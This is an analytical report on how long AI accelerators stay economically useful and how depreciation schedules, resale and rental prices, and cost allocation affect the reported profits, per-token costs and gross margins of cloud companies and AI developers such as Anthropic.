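Burry's November 2025 estimate covers Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle from 2026 to 2028. It compares their depreciation schedules of roughly four to six years with the two-to-three-year replacement cycle he considers realistic. He calculates that by 2028 the companies' schedules will overstate Oracle's profit by 26.9 percent and Meta's by 20.8 percent. Parker advises investors not to adopt these figures without a model that follows each year's purchases through each company's accounts.

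The effect of the assumed useful life on depreciation depends heavily on how fast spending grows. If a company doubles its spending every year and spends $16 billion this year, its depreciation is $5.3 billion with a six-year life and $9.3 billion with a three-year life, a difference of $4.1 billion. If it then keeps spending $16 billion every year, the difference disappears after a few years, because depreciation settles at $16 billion under either assumption. Burry's claim is about a period of rapid growth, when assuming a longer life lets companies postpone reporting a large part of a rising cost.

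Burry's total now looks low if his assumed useful lives are right, because spending has grown so much since November 2025. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent $200.5 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026. If 60 percent of that went on servers and networking, yearly depreciation on those purchases is about $20 billion with a six-year life and $40 billion with a three-year life. Those purchases alone would add $40 billion to the understatement of depreciation over 2027 and 2028, almost a quarter of what Burry estimated for five companies over three years.

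Other estimates of the effect vary widely. Barclays calculated in 2025 that higher depreciation would cut earnings per share at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta by 5 to 10 percent. The Economist calculated that three-year lives would reduce the combined market value of Burry's five companies by $780 billion, and two-year lives by $1.6 trillion. But it assumed that share prices would fall in proportion to pre-tax profit. A new depreciation schedule does not change the cash a company receives or pays, so investors who already value these companies on cash would have little reason to sell. The shares would be worth less if the machines actually stopped generating income sooner.

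### The replies from Nvidia and the cloud companies

Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years, based on how long the chips have lasted and how heavily they use them. This is weak evidence on its own, because Burry disputes those schedules and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if investors thought each one lost its value in three years.

Yardeni Research's *The Debate About the Quality of AI Earnings* (2025) sets out a better argument from the cloud companies. A company trains its most advanced models on the newest accelerators and moves the older ones to inference or other less demanding work. An accelerator that is too slow for a frontier training run may still be useful for inference for years. Yardeni Research agrees with the companies and adds that many data centres from before the AI boom still run on their original chips. But those data centres were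 mostly built for ordinary cloud computing, where technology moved more slowly, so they are weak evidence of how long accelerators will stay useful.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the DealBook Summit in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. In January, for example, Microsoft (2026) reported getting 50 percent more work out of the systems that run OpenAI's models for its Copilot assistants. In July, Microsoft (2026) said it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads since the start of the year, but it did not say how much of the increase came from software or from older chips.

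Software improvements make an old accelerator more useful to its owner, but they protect its earnings only if rivals and newer chips do not benefit equally. If an improvement doubles the output of every accelerator, every supplier can offer twice as much computing, and the price of each task will tend to fall, so the old machine does more work but earns about the same. A company gains more if it keeps the improvement to itself or uses the machines for its own products.

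Burry answers all of these replies by arguing that "just because something is used does not mean it is profitable." He compares old accelerators to the aircraft that airlines keep for busy holidays, which fly but earn very little and have almost no resale value.

### Breakdown, obsolescence and lost earnings

Breakdowns alone are unlikely to justify a three-year useful life. If 5 percent of accelerators failed beyond repair every year, 86 percent would still work after three years and 74 percent after six. It would take a failure rate of about 21 percent a year for half to fail within three years. Critics argue, according to Yardeni Research, that running AI chips at 60 to 70 percent of capacity on demanding work wears them out faster. A company that owns many thousands of accelerators can still budget for a steady rate of failure.

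Technical obsolescence is harder to plan for, because it depends on what chip designers do next. Nvidia now aims to release a new generation of chips every year. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the previous generation. Microsoft reports that its Maia 200 chip does 30 percent more work per dollar than the latest hardware already in its fleet.

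Bitcoin mining computers are a precedent for hardware that becomes unprofitable to run long before it breaks. DSHR's Blog cites estimates that they had an economic life of about 16 months, while some mining companies depreciated them over five years. But miners compete for a fixed number of new coins, so each faster machine reduces what the others earn. AI developers buy more computing power when its price falls, so older accelerators are more likely to stay in use than old mining computers.

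The previous section's example can be used to estimate how quickly an accelerator loses earning power. Suppose that each year's new accelerator costs $50,000 and uses $1,230 of electricity, but does 40 percent more work than the previous year's model. The 40 percent figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly energy efficiency improves. Suppose also that suppliers compete until a new accelerator earns its owner exactly 10 percent a year. The price of computing then falls by 29 percent a year, and so does the revenue from every accelerator already in service.

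A new accelerator would have to bring in about $22,500 in its first year to be worth buying. The table shows what happens in later years. Its last column uses a front-loaded schedule that charges 6/21 of the price in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth.

| Year of use | Revenue ($) | Left after electricity ($) | Profit with straight-line depreciation over six years ($) | Profit with front-loaded depreciation over six years ($) |
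|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,480 | 21,250 | 12,920 | 6,960 |
| 2 | 16,060 | 14,830 | 6,490 | 2,920 |
| 3 | 11,470 | 10,240 | 1,910 | 720 |
| 4 | 8,190 | 6,960 | −1,370 | −180 |
| 5 | 5,850 | 4,620 | −3,710 | −140 |
| 6 | 4,180 | 2,950 | −5,380 | 570 |

For nine years, the accelerator earns enough to pay for its electricity, so its owner could truthfully call it useful after the six-year depreciation schedule ends. But it earns 73 percent of its lifetime income in the first three years. With straight-line depreciation, the owner reports large profits at the start and losses from the fourth year on. While the owner's fleet is growing, the profits on new accelerators hide the losses on old ones.

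On these assumptions, both sides of the dispute are partly right. Six years is a reasonable, even cautious, estimate of how long the machine will be worth running, but charging the same amount every year understates the early cost. The front-loaded schedule fits the income much better and keeps the six-year life. National Law Review also suggests front-loading depreciation for equipment that loses most of its value early and then stabilises.

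The result depends on how fast accelerators improve. If new ones improved by only 10 percent a year, income would fall slowly and a straight line would fit it fairly well. The example also leaves out the costs of maintenance, staff and space, which would shorten the working life, and it ignores power shortages, which could lead an owner to replace machines early.

### What used chips sell for

Resale prices are a way to check how long accelerators stay useful without relying on managers' forecasts. By their third year, Nvidia's H100 systems were selling for less than half the price of new ones, according to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report cited in the National Law Review.

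These resale prices are stronger evidence against a three-year life than against six-year schedules, though critics often cite them against the latter. A buyer who pays nearly half the new price for a three-year-old machine must expect it to earn money for several more years. On a six-year straight-line schedule, a machine's book value after three years is half its purchase price, but in the competitive example above, a buyer would pay about 45 percent of the new price after two years and 29 percent after three. A used price somewhat below half is therefore consistent with a machine that has a long working life but loses value early.

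Comparing used prices with new prices can also mislead. Suppose a company paid $40,000 for a chip, and the same model now costs $30,000 new and $14,000 used. The used price is 47 percent of the new price but 35 percent of what the company paid. Few used accelerators are sold, so one large sale could change the used price considerably. A shortage of new chips would raise it.

Lenders care about these prices because they may have to sell the chips if a borrower defaults. DSHR's Blog describes a hypothetical lender that uses a five-year depreciation schedule to value a one-year-old accelerator at 80 percent of its cost, when a buyer would offer only 20 percent. If H100s kept close to half their value into a third year, the 20 percent figure is much too low for normal conditions, though it could be realistic if many borrowers defaulted at once.

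### Whether high rents show durability or a shortage

Rental prices measure a chip's earning power more directly, but they depend on the provider. An Nvidia B200 cost about $50,000 when it came out in late 2024. Bryce Elder of the Financial Times, quoted on DSHR's Blog, reported that it rented for around $3.20 an hour in early 2025 and for as little as $2.80 later that year. Newer, smaller companies accounted for most of the fall, while the large cloud companies hardly changed their prices.

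A B200 rented every hour of the year at $2.80 an hour would bring in about $24,500, so two years of rent would roughly equal the purchase price. A more cautious owner might assume that the machine is rented 70 percent of the time and that the rental price falls by 20 percent a year. After paying $1,230 a year for electricity, that owner would not recover the purchase price until the fifth year, even before paying for installation, staff or interest. To break even, the owner would need the machine to last longer than Burry assumes.

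The B200's rent fell at an annual rate of roughly 20 percent, compared with 29 percent in the competitive example. Either chips were improving more slowly than in the example, or demand was growing faster than suppliers could install new machines. Microsoft's unmet demand and the premium that Anthropic paid for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 both suggest a shortage.

In a shortage, customers rent old accelerators because they can't get new ones, so high rents are a poor guide to what the same chips will earn once supply catches up. dshr expects their value to vanish then. The competitive example suggests a smaller fall, since a five-year-old machine still earns more than three times the cost of its electricity even with no shortage. But its income is well below the depreciation on a six-year straight-line schedule, so its owner would report a loss on it.

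In January, while customers were waiting for capacity, Microsoft listed "continued replacement of end-of-life server and networking equipment" among the demands on its new supply. This shows that some machines are not worth keeping even in a shortage, although Microsoft did not give their age or say how many were accelerators.

Contracts protect owners for only part of the time they expect to use their machines. Microsoft's contracts with business customers, which also cover software such as Office, had a value-weighted average of 2.3 years left in July 2026. Some of its servers have a six-year life, so it will have to renew contracts or find new customers for much of that time. The AWS contracts, with an average of 6.1 years left, give Amazon more protection if rents fall. Renewals are a much better test of how long accelerators stay useful than rents during a shortage, because a customer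 renewing in 2029 will compare the price of an old accelerator with the price of a new one.

### Four ways to value a chip

Rajgopal argues that people on both sides of the depreciation debate use different measures of a chip's value without saying so. The measures are what the company paid, what the chip will earn inside the business, what a buyer would pay for it, and what the same amount of computing would cost today. The table shows all four for a four-year-old accelerator from the competitive example.

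| Measure | Value ($) | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cost less depreciation | 16,700 | $50,000 on a six-year straight-line schedule |
| Replacement value | 13,000 | A new $50,000 machine does 3.8 times as much work |
| Value in use | 8,800 | Five more years of income, discounted at 10 percent |
| Exit value | up to 8,800 | What a buyer with the same costs and income would pay, before moving the machine |

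Each measure suits a different purpose. Auditors can easily check historical cost, and it holds managers responsible for what they spent, but a company that bought during a shortage records a higher value for the same chip than one that bought a year later. Replacement value shows how cheaply a rival with new equipment could compete. Value in use is the right basis for deciding whether to keep a machine running, but outsiders cannot observe it and managers tend to be optimistic about it. Exit value is only a cross-check for Meta, which uses its chips to choose advertisements and does not sell the chips.

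The accelerator's book value is almost twice its value in use, yet its owner may never have to write it down. Over the two years left on its depreciation schedule, the machine will bring in about $7,600 after electricity, less than its book value of $16,700. But companies usually test groups of assets for impairment. If the owner groups it with one new accelerator, the pair has a book value of $66,700 and expected income of about $68,400, so the owner doesn't have to write anything down. A growing company can keep avoiding a write-down this way as long as it adds enough new machines.

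### Rajgopal's reconstruction of Meta's fleet

Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to see how much an outsider can learn that way. He chose Meta partly because it has disclosed more than its rivals about how many chips it owns. He published his assumptions in a spreadsheet, so other analysts can test them.

He uses the study to separate questions that the debate often merges: whether a company spreads the cost of its chips over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep up with its rivals, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. "Old chips that still work do not prove the accounting is right," he writes, and they don't prove that the investment was good either. Replacing a chip quickly also doesn't prove that the old one had lost its value, since its owner may be using it for other work.

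The cost of funding has to be tested separately from the depreciation schedule, as the $10 billion cluster shows. If the machines last exactly five years, a five-year schedule is correct and the supplier reports $3 billion of operating income over their life. But the cluster's yearly income of $2.6 billion before depreciation, discounted at 10 percent a year, is worth $9.86 billion at the time of purchase, slightly less than the cluster cost. Investors who could have earned 10 percent elsewhere would have done better to do so, even though the accounts were accurate and showed a profit every year.

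Interpreting a company's claims about durability requires knowing the age of its fleet. If a company has doubled its purchases every year for five years, more than half of its accelerators are in their first year of use, and only 3 percent are in their fifth. A report from this company that nearly all of its accelerators still worked and were fully occupied would be almost no evidence of how they will perform at six years old.

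Outsiders can also overestimate asset lives when they calculate them from published totals. Suppose a company has paid $100 billion for equipment, of which $30 billion is not yet in service, and depreciates the rest over five years. Its yearly depreciation is $14 billion. Dividing $100 billion by $14 billion gives an apparent life of just over seven years, two more than the company assumes. Elder warns that comparing capital expenditure with depreciation exaggerates asset lives in this way.

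In a shorter version of his study for Forbes, Rajgopal called on Meta to publish a fleet table that investors can audit. To answer his question about depreciation, the table would need to show how many chips of each generation Meta bought each year, what they cost, their current book value, and how many it has retired. It would also need to distinguish chips that do valuable work from those that are merely switched on, to show whether old chips are still worth running.

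Parker asks for similar evidence from all the large buyers. He wants them to state a separate useful life for each type of equipment, give the date of their last review, and say whether they checked their estimates against resale prices and other companies' equipment retirements. He also wants them to disclose and test their assumptions about moving old accelerators to less demanding work.

A few years of such tables would narrow the dispute considerably. Suppose one showed that a company bought 100,000 accelerators in 2023 and still had 90,000 running at the end of 2028. Breakdowns would not be the problem. If the company had rented most of them to outside customers at a quarter of the original price, the six-year life would look sound, but the straight-line depreciation charge would have been too low in the early years. If it had moved most of them to internal jobs with no market price,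 investors would still have to rely on its managers' estimate of what that work was worth.

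## How accelerator lifetimes change the cost of training and serving models

To work out what a model costs, a developer needs a price for one hour of an accelerator's time. For a machine it owns, that price is the yearly cost of the capital tied up in the machine, plus a year of power and upkeep, divided by the hours the machine works in a year. The capital cost is the level payment that would repay the purchase price with interest over the machine's life:

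yearly capital cost = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here P is the price, r is the yearly cost of money and n is the life in years. An accelerator that costs $50,000 and lasts five years has a capital cost of $13,190 a year if r is 10 percent. If it runs 80 percent of the time, or 7,008 hours a year, that comes to $1.88 an hour.

The price is realistic for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts a rack of 72 GPUs at about $3 million, or $42,000 per GPU, excluding the building and cooling. Electricity costs about $1,230 a year, as calculated earlier. Upkeep costs another $1,500 a year at 3 percent of the purchase price, the rate used in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a study of inference costs. Electricity and upkeep together add 39 cents an hour.

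| Life of the accelerator | Capital cost per hour ($) | With power and upkeep ($) | Training run of 50 million hours ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 2.87 | 3.26 | 163 |
| Four years | 2.25 | 2.64 | 132 |
| Five years | 1.88 | 2.27 | 114 |
| Six years | 1.64 | 2.03 | 101 |

A run of 50 million accelerator-hours would occupy about 29,000 of these accelerators for three months. Assuming they last three years instead of six adds about $62 million to the run's cost, seven times the cost of its electricity.

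Idle time affects hourly cost as much as lifespan does. A machine that lasts six years but is used only half the time costs $3.24 an hour, almost the same as one that lasts three years and is used 80 percent of the time.

Many estimates leave out the cost of capital. *Beyond Benchmarks* divides an accelerator's price by the hours in its lifetime, which gives 64 cents an hour for one that costs 120,000 yuan and lasts three years. Including interest at 10 percent would raise this to 78 cents. Company accounts do much the same, because they report interest below operating income. With straight-line depreciation over five years, an owner would record a cost of about $91 million for the training run in the table, while a renter would pay the full $114 million.

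### The cost of a served token

Developers measure inference in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The cost of a million tokens is the accelerator's hourly cost divided by the millions of tokens it processes in an hour.

The number of tokens a chip processes per second depends heavily on software. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) describes tests in which an Nvidia B300 chip ran the open model DeepSeek R1. The chip processed about 1,000 tokens a second with none of three software improvements, 8,000 with two of them and 14,000 with all three. The table applies the hourly costs above to these speeds.

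| Tokens per second | Three-year life (cents per million tokens) | Five-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91 | 63 | 56 |
| 8,000 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| 14,000 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Halving the machine's life raises the cost of a token by about 60 percent, while running it without the improvements raises the cost fourteenfold. An outsider's estimate of a developer's serving costs can therefore be much further off because of a wrong throughput figure than because of a wrong depreciation figure. Throughput also depends on how long users wait, because an accelerator that handles many requests together processes more tokens in total but answers each user more slowly.

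The costs in the table are far below Anthropic's list prices, which for Opus 5.5 are $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Sacra. But customers pay much less than list price on average. Nishball and colleagues estimated that an earlier version, Opus 4.7, brought in 99 cents per million tokens on agent tasks, although its list prices were $5 and $25. Most of those tokens were repeated input, which Anthropic sells at a large discount. Opus may also need far more computing per token than DeepSeek R1, so the difference between the table's costs and Anthropic's prices is not Anthropic's margin.

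### Why an older accelerator earns less

An accelerator's hourly income is the number of tokens it processes in an hour multiplied by the price per token, and newer chips push that price down. Nishball and colleagues report that Nvidia's GB300 system processes about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the older H100 but costs about 70 percent more to own and run, so its cost per token is about a tenth of the H100's. The GB300 processes 32 times as many tokens per chip when it uses a more compact number format that the H100 does not support.

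Suppose an H100 costs $2.27 an hour and a GB300 chip costs $3.86. If competition pushed token prices down to the GB300's cost, the H100 would earn 23 cents an hour. That would not cover the 39 cents an hour that power and upkeep cost in this example, so the owner would switch it off.

Customers were in fact paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Much of the difference is due to the shortage of computing power, since there are still too few of the newest chips for them to set the price. The 17-fold advantage also comes from running each chip in its best configuration on one large model, and the H100 does better on some other work.

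Token prices have fallen faster than accelerators have improved. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models, and found that the quality-adjusted price of inference falls by about 70 percent a year. Most of the fall comes from better new models, since AI developers seldom cut the prices of existing ones.

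If token prices fell by 70 percent a year, an accelerator that could only produce the same answers at the same rate would earn 30 percent of its original income after one year and 9 percent after two. But H100 rents on one-year contracts rose by 40 percent between October 2025 and May 2026, according to Nishball and colleagues. An old accelerator can run new models, so it can produce more or better answers per hour. To keep its income steady after a 70 percent price fall, it would need to produce 3.3 times as much work of a given quality. Token prices are therefore a poor guide to how fast hardware loses value. The life of a model is also a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically stop serving a model version after 16 months, so an accelerator that lasts five years can outlast three successive versions.

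### What an hour costs as the machine ages

The formula at the start of this section assigns the same cost to every hour of a machine's life, which is fair only if every hour is worth the same. Suppose the accelerator's yearly income, after power and upkeep, falls by 20 percent a year, roughly the pace at which B200 rental prices fell in 2025. To recover $50,000 with 10 percent interest over five years, the owner then needs $18,830 of that income in the first year and $7,710 in the fifth.

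| Year of use | Cost per hour, with power and upkeep ($) | Training run of 50 million hours ($ million) | Fall in the machine's value ($) | Straight-line depreciation ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.08 | 154 | 13,800 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2.54 | 127 | 11,400 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 105 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1.77 | 88 | 8,100 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 75 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

Each year, a machine loses value equal to that year's income minus 10 percent interest on its value at the start of the year. This loss is larger than straight-line depreciation for the first two years and smaller after that. The same training run costs twice as much on new machines as on machines in their fifth year, because the new machines could have earned more on other work.

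Straight-line depreciation would match the fall in value exactly if income fell by $1,000 a year, from $15,000 to $11,000, or 7 to 8 percent a year. It charges too little in the early years if income falls faster, and too much if income stays level or rises, as H100 rents did in early 2026. The argument for larger early charges therefore depends on the shortage ending while the machines are still in use.

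### How machines pass from training to inference

SiliconANGLE divides accelerators' move to less demanding work into three stages. They train large models in years 1 and 2, answer users' requests in years 3 and 4, and do less urgent work, such as processing documents in batches, in years 5 and 6.

It makes technical sense to use accelerators for training first and for serving later. In a frontier training run, thousands of accelerators exchange results at every step, so a few slow ones can hold up the rest. Users' requests are separate jobs, which a company can send to smaller groups of older machines. ABI Research notes that companies with mixed fleets can route work to older GPUs when a quick answer matters less. Forlini reports from the prospectus that Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to its various suppliers' chips.

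Accelerators leave frontier training well before they stop working, but later than SiliconANGLE's scheme suggests. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest when published. For five designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. A company that bought its chips 18 months after their release would have had about 2.4 years of frontier training from a typical design.

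There is also good evidence that accelerators have long second lives. *On GPU Depreciation*, by ornncompute, reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud retired its machines with Nvidia K80, P100 and P40 chips seven to nine years after the chips launched, and those with V100s after about seven and a half years. The machines themselves were younger, because Microsoft installed them after the launch. At the French supercomputer Jean Zay, GPUs do intensive work for five to six years and lighter work for several more, so *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) spreads their manufacturing emissions over ten years. A commercial owner may retire its machines sooner because, unlike a public research centre, it has to win customers from rivals with newer chips.

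Accelerators can stay in use after losing almost all their resale value. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 used V100s that runs a 70-billion-parameter model. By March 2026, a single V100 sold for $60, down 99.4 percent, and the cluster would have cost about $22,000. If each card draws 300 watts, a year's electricity for the cards costs about $23,500 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is more than the cost of the cluster.

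Developers also put their newest machines straight into inference. Nishball and colleagues attribute part of the rise in Anthropic's margins to serving customers with Blackwells in place of H100-generation chips. NVIDIA promotes its Blackwell racks mainly on the cost of inference, claiming that they cut the cost per token by a factor of 15 from the previous generation.

Some training jobs are better given to older chips, which reverses the usual order. *TIDE* (2026) presents a system that speeds up a large model by having a small "draft" model guess its next words. In its tests, an H100 was 6.76 times as fast as an older AMD MI250 at inference, but only 2.44 times as fast at training the draft model. If the H100 took over the MI250's training, the inference it gave up would be about 2.8 times what the freed MI250 could supply, so the MI250 is better used for training. This result applies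 to small models that fit on a few chips, and it does not suggest that old accelerators suit frontier training runs.

### What limits the move

Memory is often the first obstacle to running newer models on older chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Sacra. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill 35 of Nvidia's older A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, before the system stored anything about users' conversations. Mo writes in *NVIDIA A100 in 2026* that the A100 also lacks built-in support for the eight-bit number format FP8, which makes it less economical for models designed to use that format. Mo writes for GMI Cloud, which rents out newer chips, but both limits are properties of the hardware.

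Spreading a model over more chips creates a networking problem because the chips have to exchange data for every token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared Nvidia generations from the V100 to the H100 on a 70-billion-parameter model. At a fixed cost per token, each new generation needed about half as many chips and ran about 25 percent faster. An owner of older chips therefore needs to group more of them together, with good connections between the chips, which old data centres may lack.

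Small models avoid most of these problems, and software can help. The research firm Alpine Macro, cited by Fortune (2025), estimates that software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) warns that scarce power will push old chips out of data centres early and that there may not be enough demand for them second-hand. Nvidia sells more than $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year, and the market for used chips is much smaller. If a new generation arrives before that market has absorbed the last one, used-chip prices could collapse.

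Rents at the time of the note were $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, both several times the 39 cents for power and upkeep in the example, so the note was too pessimistic in claiming that they barely exceeded running costs. H100 rents have risen by about 30 percent since then. CoreWeave's co-founder Brannin McBee, quoted by PC Gamer, said that the company's prices for A100-generation chips also rose during 2025. The largest owners can also use old chips themselves, so they don't need to find a buyer. But none of this shows what would happen in a glut, when those owners would also have less work for their old chips.

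### How the split affects gross margin

Gross margin excludes training costs, so a company that reclassifies an hour of computing from inference to training raises its gross margin without changing its operating income.

According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion of its $6.8 billion compute bill on inference in 2025, which left a gross margin of 40 percent. If it had classified another tenth of the bill as research instead of inference, the margin would have been 55 percent. The same change would have moved the margin by only about 6 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026, because revenue had grown faster than compute spending.

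Estimates of Anthropic's margin in 2026 differ widely. PitchBook (2026) put it at about 44 percent for the second quarter, and Nishball and colleagues put it at over 70 percent in May. Anthropic's own figure, which excludes training, is 80 percent. Assuming compute is the only cost of serving customers, we can roughly check these figures against the prospectus. On second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, a margin of 70 percent implies that inference accounted for 62 percent of the compute bill, and a margin of 80 percent implies 42 percent. A margin of 44 percent implies serving costs of $6.5 billion, more than the entire $5.6 billion compute bill. PitchBook, which published its estimate before the prospectus, must therefore have included other costs or expected a less profitable quarter.

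Anthropic's managers know how many hours each job used, but they still have to decide how to assign the cost of idle hours. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 accelerators for $1.59 billion a year, the annual cost in the example when the accelerators last five years, and earns $2 billion from customers. The accelerators spend 40 percent of their hours serving customers, 40 percent training models, and 20 percent idle.

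| Treatment of idle hours | Cost of serving customers ($ billion) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| All charged to training | 0.64 | 68% |
| Divided equally | 0.80 | 60% |
| All charged to serving customers | 0.96 | 52% |

The developer could defend any of these. Idle hours are a cost of serving customers if the developer keeps the machines spare for busy periods, but a cost of training if it bought them for a training run that has not started. Some active hours are just as hard to classify, because a developer may run inference on a finished model for research, such as to write practice problems for its successor.

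Straight-line depreciation also makes training look cheaper and serving customers look less profitable at a company that moves accelerators from training to inference as they age. Suppose a company uses new accelerators for 50 million hours of training and accelerators in their fourth year for 50 million hours of inference. With straight-line depreciation over five years, each job costs $91 million. If the company instead charged each job for the accelerators' fall in value, using the earlier table, training would cost $118 million and inference $77 million. The gross margin on $200 million of revenue would then rise from 55 percent to 61 percent.

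A renter faces a similar choice when its contracts have different prices. If the premium that Anthropic paid for short-term compute in the third quarter was $1 billion, charging all of it to serving customers rather than to training would have lowered the gross margin by 6 percentage points. Customer demand caused the shortage, which supports charging the premium to serving, but Anthropic could have served those customers by delaying some research, which supports charging it to training.

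### Who bears the risk of early obsolescence

A company that owns the accelerators it uses bears the whole loss if they become outdated early. If it rents them from a supplier, the length of the contract largely determines who bears the loss.

In the example where income falls by 20 percent a year, a supplier that sets a new rent each year would charge $3.08 an hour in the first year and $1.49 in the fifth. It could instead offer a five-year contract at $2.27 an hour. Both options have the same present value if the forecast is right. The last column shows the yearly rents if faster chips make the capital part of the rent fall by 40 percent a year.

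| Year | Yearly rent as forecast ($ per hour) | Five-year contract ($ per hour) | Yearly rent if prices fall faster ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.08 | 2.27 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 2.54 | 2.27 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 2.27 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 2.27 | 0.74 |

The faster fall lowers each accelerator's value, measured at the time of purchase, by about $14,200, or 28 percent of its price. The supplier bears that loss under yearly rents, while a customer on a five-year contract bears it by paying $2.27 for something worth much less. A cautious supplier would charge more than $3.08 in the first year to cover the risk, so a customer on a short contract pays for protection against it even if the chips last as long as expected.

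Once the 90-day exit clause in Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX applies, SpaceX bears most of the risk that its chips become outdated, whereas Anthropic bears much more of that risk under its five-year leases for Broadcom's equipment. In the previous section's competitive example, an accelerator earned about 91 percent of its lifetime income in its first five years, so a five-year lease leaves the owner with little risk from obsolescence as long as the tenant pays.

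The large cloud contracts, which commit Anthropic to minimum payments, are harder to classify. The cloud company bears the risk of machines becoming outdated if Anthropic can spend the money on whichever chips are newest, but Anthropic bears it if the contract ties the money to particular machines at fixed prices.

A long contract can also protect the customer from rising prices. A developer that fixed its H100 rent for several years in October 2025 would have avoided the 40 percent increase that followed. Rising rents also made Anthropic's short-term compute more expensive than its multi-year contracts in the third quarter of 2026, so up to then a guaranteed price had been worth more than the flexibility to leave.
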